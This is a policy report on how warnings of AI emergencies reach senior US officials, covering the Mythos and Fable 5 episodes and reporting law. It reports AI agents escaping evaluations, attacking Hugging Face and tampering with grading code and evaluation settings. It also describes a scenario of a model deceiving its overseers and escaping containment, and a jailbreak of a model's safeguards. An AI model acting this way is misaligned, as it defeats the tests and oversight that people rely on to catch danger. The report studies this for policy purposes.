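# How warnings of an AI emergency reach senior national security officials

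## What is an AI emergency, and who sees it first?

An AI emergency is a threat from an artificial intelligence system that could cause grave harm and leaves officials only hours, days or a few weeks to act. A model might escape its developer's control, a foreign state might steal it, or users might get it to help them build a biological weapon. The first people to notice are usually engineers at the company that built the system, outside specialists who test it, or junior government staff. Only a few senior decision-makers can act on a national scale. These are officials who can order action or brief the President directly, such as the National Security Adviser or the Director of National Intelligence.

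Several routes connect the two groups. Companies report to governments, evaluators (bodies that test models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour) share their findings, and employees sometimes go to officials on their own. Most frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models, also called labs) are in the United States, so the American routes matter most. California, New York, the European Union and the United Kingdom matter where their rules bind the same companies or their institutions test the same models.

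In this report, a warning sign is an observation, such as a test result or an incident, that suggests an AI emergency may be coming or under way. A channel is an agreed route for a warning, with a known sender, recipient, form and deadline, so a researcher's friend at the White House does not count as one.

### Emergencies, incidents and slow risks

Most things that go wrong with AI are not emergencies. At a government workshop in May 2026, two officials from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, sorted AI incidents into two groups (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). In the first, somebody attacks an AI system, for instance by stealing the model or poisoning the data it learns from. In the second, the use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. The second group ranges from a chatbot that invents facts or encourages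 a user's delusions to a model that helps a criminal make a bioweapon.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by NIST, NSA and CISA, gave a narrower definition. NSA is the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and CISA is the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. (Since that autumn, federal documents have often used "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI.) The document defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which AI agents, systems that act on their own to pursue a goal, breach their operator's limits by doing something significant that nobody instructed. If an attacker planted the instruction, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. An unauthorised payment or the misuse of physical machinery can qualify,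 even if the agent hacks nothing. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

None of these definitions includes how much time officials have to act, though a shortage of time is what makes a situation an emergency. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment during a test has caused a control incident, but the company can end it by shutting the agent down and tightening its permissions, so the National Security Adviser doesn't need to be alerted urgently. Some incidents are also warning signs of something worse. Many people saw the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, that way. An emergency can also begin without an incident. A test may show that a new model is very good at breaking into computers, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, before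 the model has harmed anyone.

Slow-building risks may do as much harm as emergencies, or more, but they leave time for hearings, laws and second thoughts. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), the paper that did most to set out the problem, mentions one such risk in passing, in which companies use AI systems throughout the economy until the systems have gathered vast resources. The paper focuses instead on "time-sensitive" threats, which it compares to terrorism, military conflict and pandemics, and which it says might leave the federal government only days or weeks to mount an effective response. A risk that officials have classed as slow can become an emergency if AI progress suddenly speeds up, which is the paper's main scenario.

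### Detection, escalation and response

Wasil and colleagues divide the government's task into three stages. Detection means government officials receive information about a threat. Escalation means they correctly recognise the information as threatening and pass it to senior officials. Response means officials can intervene in time and to some effect.

Under these definitions, detection happens only when the news reaches the government, so a company's engineers may know about a danger for a month before it counts as detected. Escalation requires judgement as well as forwarding. An official who sends a report to superiors as one of forty attachments, without saying what is alarming in it, has only partly escalated it.

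A failure at any stage wastes the work done at the others. An excellent evaluation is of no use if the report stops at a desk officer, and a well-rehearsed plan for securing a data centre can't help if nobody learns that the data centre needs securing. Suppose, for illustration, that each stage works four times in five and that failures are independent. A warning would then get through all three stages only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). The stages also share a limited amount of time. If officials have fourteen days in all, and a company's staff spend six working out whom to tell and an agency spends five working out which office is responsible, the President's advisers have three left.

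Warnings do not always pass through the stages in order. A chief executive who phones a cabinet secretary completes detection and much of escalation in one call. Preparing for the last stage can also help with the middle one, because an official who has read a plan for a particular threat has some idea what that threat would look like. The framework is still useful for finding where a warning stopped.

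It also helps prevent a common confusion between reporting and responding. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguished the two in its slides for the same May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The slides define incident reporting as a formal notice that a company sends to an authority within a set period after the event, and incident response as the work of containing the event while it is happening. The Forum cautioned governments against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. That caution is sound, because a report filed after the event helps only with detection, perhaps late, and not with the other two stages. The Forum also advised against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, which is harder to accept for emergencies. Companies have an obvious interest in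 longer deadlines, and when there is only a week to act, an incomplete account on the first day is more useful than a thorough one on the eighth.

### The loss-of-control scenario

Wasil and colleagues looked for weak points by writing three stories and asking how the government would fare in each. They call the stories "merely illustrative" and concede that the longest one's particular ending, in which an AI system takes over using engineered pandemics, is quite unlikely taken on its own. The paper dates from 2024, before the events of 2026, and describes the government under the Biden administration.

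In the main story, a lab has a new model that is very good at AI research. The previous model had already made the company's research two or three times as fast, and early estimates for the new one are ten times. To stay ahead of their rivals, the company's leaders set the model to work on building its own successors. Tests then show that the model can nearly deceive the scientists who oversee it, recognise when it is being tested, and find holes in the software meant to contain it. The safety team asks for a slowdown. The leaders refuse, arguing that a less careful competitor would otherwise get there first. A few days to a few months later, the model has far surpassed the best human scientists, and earlier versions of it have designed most of the safeguards that are supposed to contain it.

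Some employees see where this is heading and expect their leaders to continue anyway. They would make good witnesses, but they do not know whom in government to contact or how bad the situation must look before anyone there would take them seriously.

Formal reporting would not necessarily have helped them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of certain powerful models to share the results of their safety tests. Wasil and colleagues point out that if researchers noticed a worrying ability during development, outside any formal test, the company had no duty to tell the government, and even a duty to tell would not have included a duty to act. Government evaluators might have found the ability, but only if the lab chose to let them test the model it was using internally.

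Suppose the news gets out anyway and reaches a government staffer. Detection has succeeded, but the staffer who reads that a model has dangerous capabilities does not know where to send the report. Commerce has the evaluators, Homeland Security has the tip lines and the intelligence agencies have the secure rooms, but a report about an AI system that speeds up AI research does not clearly belong to any of them. Uncertainty about who does what has persisted since the paper was published, at least on the industry side. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 that drew more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the NIST bulletin announcing the workshop's report, still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters to clarify.

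Even if the staffer finds a senior official who will listen, the official may not see the problem. A model that runs machine-learning experiments ten times faster than people do is less obviously a security matter than one that can design a pathogen, and it sounds like good news for American industry. The danger is that a better model does better research, which produces a still better model, and skills such as hacking and deception grow along with the rest while the work on controlling them falls behind. An official who does not know that argument has no reason to treat the report as urgent. In the story, national security officials have heard of an "intelligence explosion", as people call this kind of runaway improvement, and do not dismiss it, but they rank it below China and the misuse of AI by people. Even an official who is persuaded may not know whom to call next, or how to triage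 the report by credibility, severity and urgency.

Wasil and colleagues identify the gaps by reasoning through a hypothetical story, and they present the stranded staffer as a plausible figure, not a real case. Their scenarios also rest on assumptions that researchers dispute, including that AI systems able to do AI research could sharply accelerate progress and that developers may be unable to control what such systems aim at. They argue that a government should prepare for what is plausible without waiting for certainty, since scientific agreement may come only when the emergency is close. Readers can reject some of these assumptions and still accept the narrower point about escalation, because having no designated recipient for a warning is a problem whatever the threat turns out to be.

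The story also shows why the government would need to act within days. According to the paper, it should use the first 48 hours to halt further development of the system, secure it against theft and bring AI experts and national security experts together. The President and senior advisers would then decide what to do next. But the best time to step in is before the rapid improvement begins, when the only warning signs are test scores and some employees' unease.

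### What early warning is worth

The same point about time is clearer in the other two scenarios, because each contains a moment after which most of the government's options are gone. Both concern a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that define the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

In one scenario, a lab has voluntarily paused work on a dangerous model, and a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help. If American intelligence detects the plan beforehand, the government can lock down the data centre, press the suspected state through diplomacy or disrupt the attackers' operations. After the theft, nobody can take the weights back, and the government can only negotiate with everyone who holds a copy.

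In the other, a company publishes the weights of a model that could help people make biological weapons. Its executives trust the built-in safeguards, but some of its scientists do not. Within a few months, somebody finds a cheap way around them. If the scientists' doubts had reached an official before publication, the government could have tried to stop the release or demanded proof that it was safe. Afterwards, it can only defend against the weapons. The model also helps its users get past the screening meant to catch people buying dangerous biological materials.

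Who sees the danger first depends on the kind of danger. Wasil and colleagues expect researchers at the labs to be among the first to notice a new capability or a weak safeguard. A planned theft from a lab is more likely to show up in intercepted communications, and the lab may be the last to hear of it.

### Who knows what, and who can give orders

In the United States, the people who know a model best and those with the authority to act on a threat are at opposite ends of the reporting chain. The table lists the main people and bodies along that chain in rough order.

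| Who | What they know | What they can order |
|---|---|---|
| **Company safety staff**: employees of a lab who test its models and watch how they behave | The most, and the earliest, including about models the public has not seen | Very little; they can ask for a pause, and the company's leaders decide |
| **Independent evaluators**: outside bodies, such as the non-profit METR, that test models | What the developer agrees to show them | Nothing |
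| **CAISSI**: the Commerce Department's AI evaluation centre | Results of its own tests, and what companies share with it voluntarily | Nothing; it has agreements with companies and no power over them |
| **CISA**: the civilian cybersecurity agency, part of Homeland Security | Attacks on government networks and critical infrastructure | Emergency security measures at civilian federal agencies |
| **Intelligence agencies**: the NSA, the CIA and others, under the Director of National Intelligence | What foreign states intend, and what they may have stolen | Their own intelligence work; the Director can brief the President |
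| **National Security Council**: the President's forum for security policy, with a staff under the National Security Adviser | What the agencies send up | Meetings, and the options that go to the President; it advises and coordinates |
| **President** | What advisers bring | Action by any federal agency, including the armed forces; an order to a private company needs a basis in law |

The White House has also had a task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, since October 2026 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

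Of the bodies on this list, a technically minded official would probably think of CAISSI first, and it has had three names in under two years. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It still had that name on 21 July 2026, when *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that its head had left after three months. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order directed all departments and agencies to use "superintelligence" or "SI" instead, though some have gone on writing "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing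 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The exact day of the change is unclear, but the September order is the likely reason for it.

The new name did not bring new powers. According to NIST's page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also works on evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. The page's examples of priority risks are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They do not include AI that automates AI research, the danger the senior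 official in the scenario failed to recognise.

The centre is also small. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The head of NIST was running it as acting director, after one director had lasted days and the next a few months. As of summer 2026 the centre had no basis in statute, but in June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give it one, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

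## How did warnings reach officials in the emergencies of 2026?

Senior officials heard about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, before its launch. Anthropic told the government about it in spring 2026, and in June the government made the company take it offline after a warning from Amazon. In separate incidents, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. These incidents came to light more slowly, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own.

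### Anthropic's discovery and its notice to the government

Anthropic's staff learned in February what Mythos could do. The company opened an early version to internal users on 24 February, according to the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and tests. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who studies how hackers could abuse the company's models, tried it that month. The results staggered him, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*.

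Testers used the model to find critical software flaws that normally only the world's best hackers would uncover. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*, Anthropic's leaders began to worry that the model was a national security risk and decided against a general release. Instead, they set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to some 40 companies and other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools.

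The public first heard of the model about two weeks before the launch, when a draft blog post leaked because somebody had misconfigured Anthropic's publishing system. In the draft, the company predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

By then the government may already have known. An Anthropic official said the company had briefed senior officials across the government before any external release, and had described what the model could do for both attackers and defenders. The talks included CISA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, then still named CAISI, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). Several outlets carried the same account, but all of them got it from the company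 or from people close to the matter, and none gave a date. Torre News' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) adds a little support from the government's side, reporting that Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology companies about AI security before the release.

Six weeks passed between 24 February and the launch on 7 April. Without the date of the notice, it is unclear whether officials had more than a month to prepare or only a few days. Either way, the notice covered detection and most of escalation at once, because the company told senior officials directly what was alarming.

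How much time the country had was a matter of judgement. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that openly available models would match the leading ones at finding flaws in about six months. By that estimate, Mythos was not yet an emergency in April, as long as Anthropic kept control of it. If someone had stolen the model, or found a way around its safeguards after a wider release, the six months could have shrunk to days.

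### Alarm at the Treasury, and a cyber agency without access

Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury on Tuesday 7 April, the day of the launch, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Most of the bankers were already in Washington for other meetings. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Bessent and Powell wanted to be sure that the banks knew of the risk and were taking precautions. Canada's finance ministry and central bank discussed the model with Canadian bank executives that Friday.

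Ten days after the launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a White House meeting that included Susie Wiles, the President's chief of staff. By then, officials wanted to use Mythos as well as guard against it. The White House budget office was preparing protections that could let federal agencies use the model, the Miami Herald reported, and the Treasury wanted to use it to find weaknesses in its own systems.

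CISA, which helps protect banks, power plants and other infrastructure from hackers, had the most obvious need for Mythos but no access to it. It had received only a briefing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 21 April. The NSA was using the model, and the Commerce Department's centre was reportedly testing it. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce under the second Trump administration, though Axios could not establish whether that was why it lacked access. Platformer had reported earlier that Anthropic was offering to help the government evaluate Mythos and that it was unclear whether anyone had accepted.

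The access gap, the difference between what a developer knows and what an official can see, varied by agency. CISA's staff could repeat what Anthropic had told them, but could not check it or find out which of the systems they help protect were most exposed.

A separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made all this harder. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In response, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and declared it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued and in March won a court order blocking the ban. Anthropic's officials were therefore warning the government while the company was suing it, and the NSA was using a product from a company that its parent department had labelled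 a risk.

### Pressure for controls before June

Besides Anthropic, companies with early access to Mythos also warned the administration in the spring that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, according to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026). Some officials then raised the idea of strict licensing. Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser, suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as makers of new drugs do. Figures close to Silicon Valley objected. The executive order that President Trump signed in early June set up only a voluntary process, in which developers could give the government up to a month to examine a model before its release.

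National security officials had meanwhile begun to distrust Anthropic. Some weeks earlier, the company had given the government a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, many of them abroad, and the administration had approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China, according to a Washington Post report summarised in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which other press accounts named as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

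Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced that about 150 new organisations would join the project. It said the wider access followed several weeks of close work with Anthropic's partners, the security industry and the US government. According to the Post's report, however, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released the public version of the model. The NSA therefore already wanted to act when news of a jailbreak reached the administration.

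### Who brought the jailbreak to the government?

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public with safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Within two days, Amazon researchers testing Fable had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and Amazon told Anthropic about it.

Herrera and Nolan describe what came next as almost accidental. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned his researchers' findings on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take the findings to Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of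 other companies.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a somewhat different account, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak. Both accounts can be true if Jassy raised the matter during the day and Amazon sent the details later. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios, which does not name them or describe what they knew. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters that Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week. The other companies' calls gave officials further reason for alarm only if those companies had made separate discoveries, rather than passing on Amazon's finding.

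It is also uncertain whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. A source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps such conversations private. If the government did ask for feedback, it had the beginnings of a channel for warnings from a trusted company. If not, it was lucky to hear of the danger from an executive who happened to be on the phone.

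Amazon's motives are hard to judge as well. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown, which makes its warning more credible. It was also one of the first companies with access to Mythos, so its researchers knew what the unrestricted model could do.

### The order of 12 June

The main events from the release of Fable to its return were these. Times are for the US East Coast.

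- **Tuesday 9 June.** Anthropic releases Fable 5. The company had told the government several times that the release was coming, and nobody objected, a source close to Anthropic told Axios.
- **Thursday 11 June.** Jassy speaks to White House officials and then to Bessent. Amazon and other companies call more officials that evening.
- **Friday 12 June, early.** Administration officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one of them.
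- **Friday, 1 p.m.** The government telephones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down because of a national security threat, according to a source at the company, who said the caller gave no details of the threat.
- **Friday, 5:21 p.m.** Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placing the two models under export controls.
- **Friday, about 10 p.m.** Users lose access.
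- **Sunday 14 June.** Senior Anthropic engineers are in Washington to meet officials.
- **Tuesday 16 June.** The talks end with the controls still in place.
- **Thursday 18 June.** Politico reports that the two sides are working on a deal, which would include a shared way of judging how dangerous future jailbreaks are.
- **Tuesday 30 June.** Anthropic restores access after an agreement with the government.

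The letter came about a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent. It was the first time the administration had stepped in to limit the release of a leading AI model.

Sources disagree about what happened on Friday. Herrera and Nolan's source on the Anthropic side said the ultimatum came with no earlier sign that the government saw Fable as a threat. The official who spoke to Axios described hours of talks beforehand. If "early Friday" meant the morning, one of these accounts is wrong. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* reports that David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the administration's version on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but he had refused.

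Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the newest version of the restricted model, available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not mention a shutdown, but Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, and breaking the order could bring criminal and civil penalties, so it switched the models off for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced government evaluators, lost its access too, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

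Export controls were an awkward tool. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick had relied on powers never designed for AI systems that the public uses over the internet, and called the letter's legal basis very shaky. Herrera and Nolan add that courts had previously treated published computer code as protected speech, so it was unclear whether the order would survive a First Amendment challenge. But a cabinet secretary could impose export controls within hours, and the June executive order, which was voluntary, offered nothing comparable.

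### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the government had supplied only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no specifics. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak described in that evidence essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration that revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find the same ones without a jailbreak. Anthropic had also read a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and it wrote that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could match the abilities shown there.

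Anthropic's argument depends on a distinction between narrow jailbreaks, which get some forbidden help out of a model in particular circumstances, and universal ones, which remove the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. It wrote that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, although its own staff, the US government, the British institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in all looking for one. It suspected that no developer can prevent narrow jailbreaks. It planned to keep them narrow, make universal ones hard to find, and watch for attacks so that it could stop them. It argued that developers could hardly release anything if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model.

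One outside expert who saw the report, Luta Security head Katie Moussouris, agreed. She told Axios that Amazon's researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the model the sort of questions that defenders ask every day, which Anthropic had built it to answer. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Anthropic had given her the report, but her reading is the most useful independent evidence on the technical point.

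The administration's defenders argued that the strength of the model behind the safeguards mattered more than what the Amazon researchers happened to find. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Even if a demonstration uncovers only minor flaws, a more determined user might get further with the same method. Anthropic would reply that it had tested for this possibility and found no way to unlock the model's full abilities. An outsider cannot settle the question without the report and the test results.

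Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, blamed Anthropic's attitude. The source said the order would never have come if the company had paused access or moved to fix the problem instead of calling it isolated. This criticism of how Anthropic handled the warning could be fair even if the jailbreak was minor.

There may also have been secret evidence. According to Fortune, Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear how officials had come to suspect this. If they were right, their haste and their refusal to give details over the telephone are much easier to understand. But Anthropic could not have searched its records for signs of such a group unless somebody had told it what to look for.

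Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan mention the Commerce Department's testing centre in their accounts of those two days, although the department issued the order. The centre's staff may have advised Lutnick without any reporter hearing of it. If they did not, officials went from a telephone call to an order without anyone qualified checking the claim.

### Senator Warner and the NSA's tests

On the Thursday when Jassy spoke to Bessent, Senator Mark Warner gave a different warning about Mythos at a Banking Committee hearing. Warner, a Virginia Democrat and the vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, argued that the government should test the most advanced models before release. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

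The remark spread after The Economist quoted it, and some people online turned it into a claim that an AI had hacked the NSA. In fact, Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had been running a joint test, through Project Glasswing, to find weaknesses in government systems. A US official later told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it had been able to exploit them in that time, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said that taking the quotation literally would be a mistake and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, Straight Arrow News reported.

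The two versions differ greatly, because a list of flaws gives a system's owner something to fix, while a break-in means that an attacker could already have been inside. The account may have changed between the people who ran the test and the hearing room, either because Rudd described the result imprecisely or because Warner misremembered what he said. Warner may also have been right, and the official may have been playing the result down. The NSA declined to comment, and outsiders can't tell which version is correct without its findings.

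Other specialists doubted that Mythos was exceptional. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the administration to lift the order. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that it was dangerous to deprive defenders of them without good reason while America's adversaries were advancing quickly. Many signatories said they regularly used other models for security work, so they knew the alternatives well, but they also had an interest in getting a useful tool back. Their letter is hard to reconcile with the alarm in April, when several leading companies in the same industry called Mythos a turning point. One explanation is that competing models had improved in the two months between.

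Warner's statement does not seem to have caused the order, and neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan connect the two. What Rudd knew from the tests may have contributed, since his agency had been asking for export controls before both the hearing and Amazon's call. The NSA's view of Mythos therefore reached the top of the government by at least two paths, one inside the administration and one through a senator, and only the senator's version could be corrected publicly.

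### What companies may have learned from June

The June restrictions affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. The administration kept OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public because it feared similar cyber risks, and lifted both sets of restrictions at the end of the month, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins. Officials had imposed the restrictions within weeks of launching a review process that was supposed to be voluntary.

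In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) likens the episode to a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went, with no standard process or shared set of facts. She thinks the way the government used its power left little trust between them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that after June, if a developer found that its next model could help people make biological weapons and no law required it to tell anyone, its executives might hesitate to approach the administration. Officials would then lose the time they needed to prepare defences. They add that officials respond to whatever comes to their attention, so a company that hides a problem may fare better than one that reports it.

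The record gives that worry some support, but less than it might seem. Anthropic briefed the government on Mythos in the spring and was not penalized for it. The order followed a report from someone else about a product that Anthropic had already released. An executive could just as well conclude that Washington will hear bad news anyway, from a customer or an investor, and that it is better to call first. That reasoning works only for models that outsiders can use, because a company such as Amazon cannot test a model that exists only inside the company that built it.

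### Agents that left their test environments

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

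OpenAI has also said that on 19 July five agents interfered with its research computers, changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). This may be the more worrying part for anyone who relies on test results as warning signs, because an official who reads that a model scored below a danger threshold has to assume that the model did not tamper with the test.

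OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The phrase fits, since developers hope to discover such behaviour in evaluations, but this evaluation led to a break-in at Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. The victim of such a break-in needs a warning at least as urgently as the government does, because it has to find out what the intruders reached and shut them out.

Anthropic's incidents show how long a company can go without knowing that it has something to report. On 30 July, it disclosed three incidents that it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what its model Claude had done in cyber evaluations where it might have reached the internet. The company had used AI agents to speed up the search, and later explained that they had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident,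 which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The fourth case had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's first search missed it, and it was found only by chance, after an outside evaluator asked for records. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and it says it has notified all the affected parties. The company deserves some credit for making the failure public. But a duty to report incidents within hours or days of discovery would have made no difference between January and August, because nobody had discovered this one.

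One of Anthropic's models also submitted visa applications during testing. Visa applications go to governments, so an official body can be affected by an incident before anyone warns it.

Months later, on 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). That allegation concerns what the company did before the attack, not whether it warned the right people quickly enough afterwards.

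The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's AI law, has also shown an interest in prevention. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so does not cover such tests. If they are right, the Commission cannot use the law to monitor a model during its most dangerous period, when its developer is still finding out what it can do.

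A lawsuit four months after the event, or an investigation five months after it, can punish carelessness and make companies more careful, but both come too late to serve as a warning. In July, the people who needed a warning had days at most.

### The cases compared

| Case | Source of the warning | First official recipient | Delay | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos's hacking ability**, February to April | Anthropic's own testers | Senior officials, with CISA and CAISI staff among those briefed; who heard first is not established | Six weeks at most between internal use and launch; the date of the briefing is not established | Anthropic limited the release; Bessent and Powell warned the banks on launch day |
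| **Mythos in tests on classified systems**, by June | Intelligence agencies working with Anthropic | General Rudd, according to Senator Warner | Not established | Warner spoke on 11 June; the NSA had already sought export controls |
| **Fable 5 jailbreak**, June | Amazon's researchers, through Andy Jassy | White House officials, then Bessent | Two days at most from release to the first call; about one more to the order | Export controls on 12 June; Anthropic restored access on 30 June |
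| **OpenAI agents at Hugging Face**, July | Not established; METR published its findings in August | Not established | Not established | California sued on 16 November; the European Commission asked questions by mid-October |
| **Anthropic's test incidents**, from January | Anthropic's searches of its transcripts | Not established | About seven months to find the January case | Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July and notified those affected; the European Commission asked questions by mid-October |

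## What must AI companies report, to whom and how fast?

As of December 2026, an AI company that finds a dangerous ability in one of its models usually has no legal duty to tell anyone quickly. The laws in force cover incidents, mostly ones in which someone has already been harmed. Companies report these to a state agency in California and to the European Commission, and from January they will also report to New York State. No federal statute requires them to report AI incidents to the US government, although several bills in Congress would.

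States acted before the federal government. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, the Trump administration focused on winning the AI race against China and removing rules it thought burdensome, while states kept passing AI laws. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

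### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The law requires reports of "critical safety incidents", a term that covers four kinds of event:

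- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
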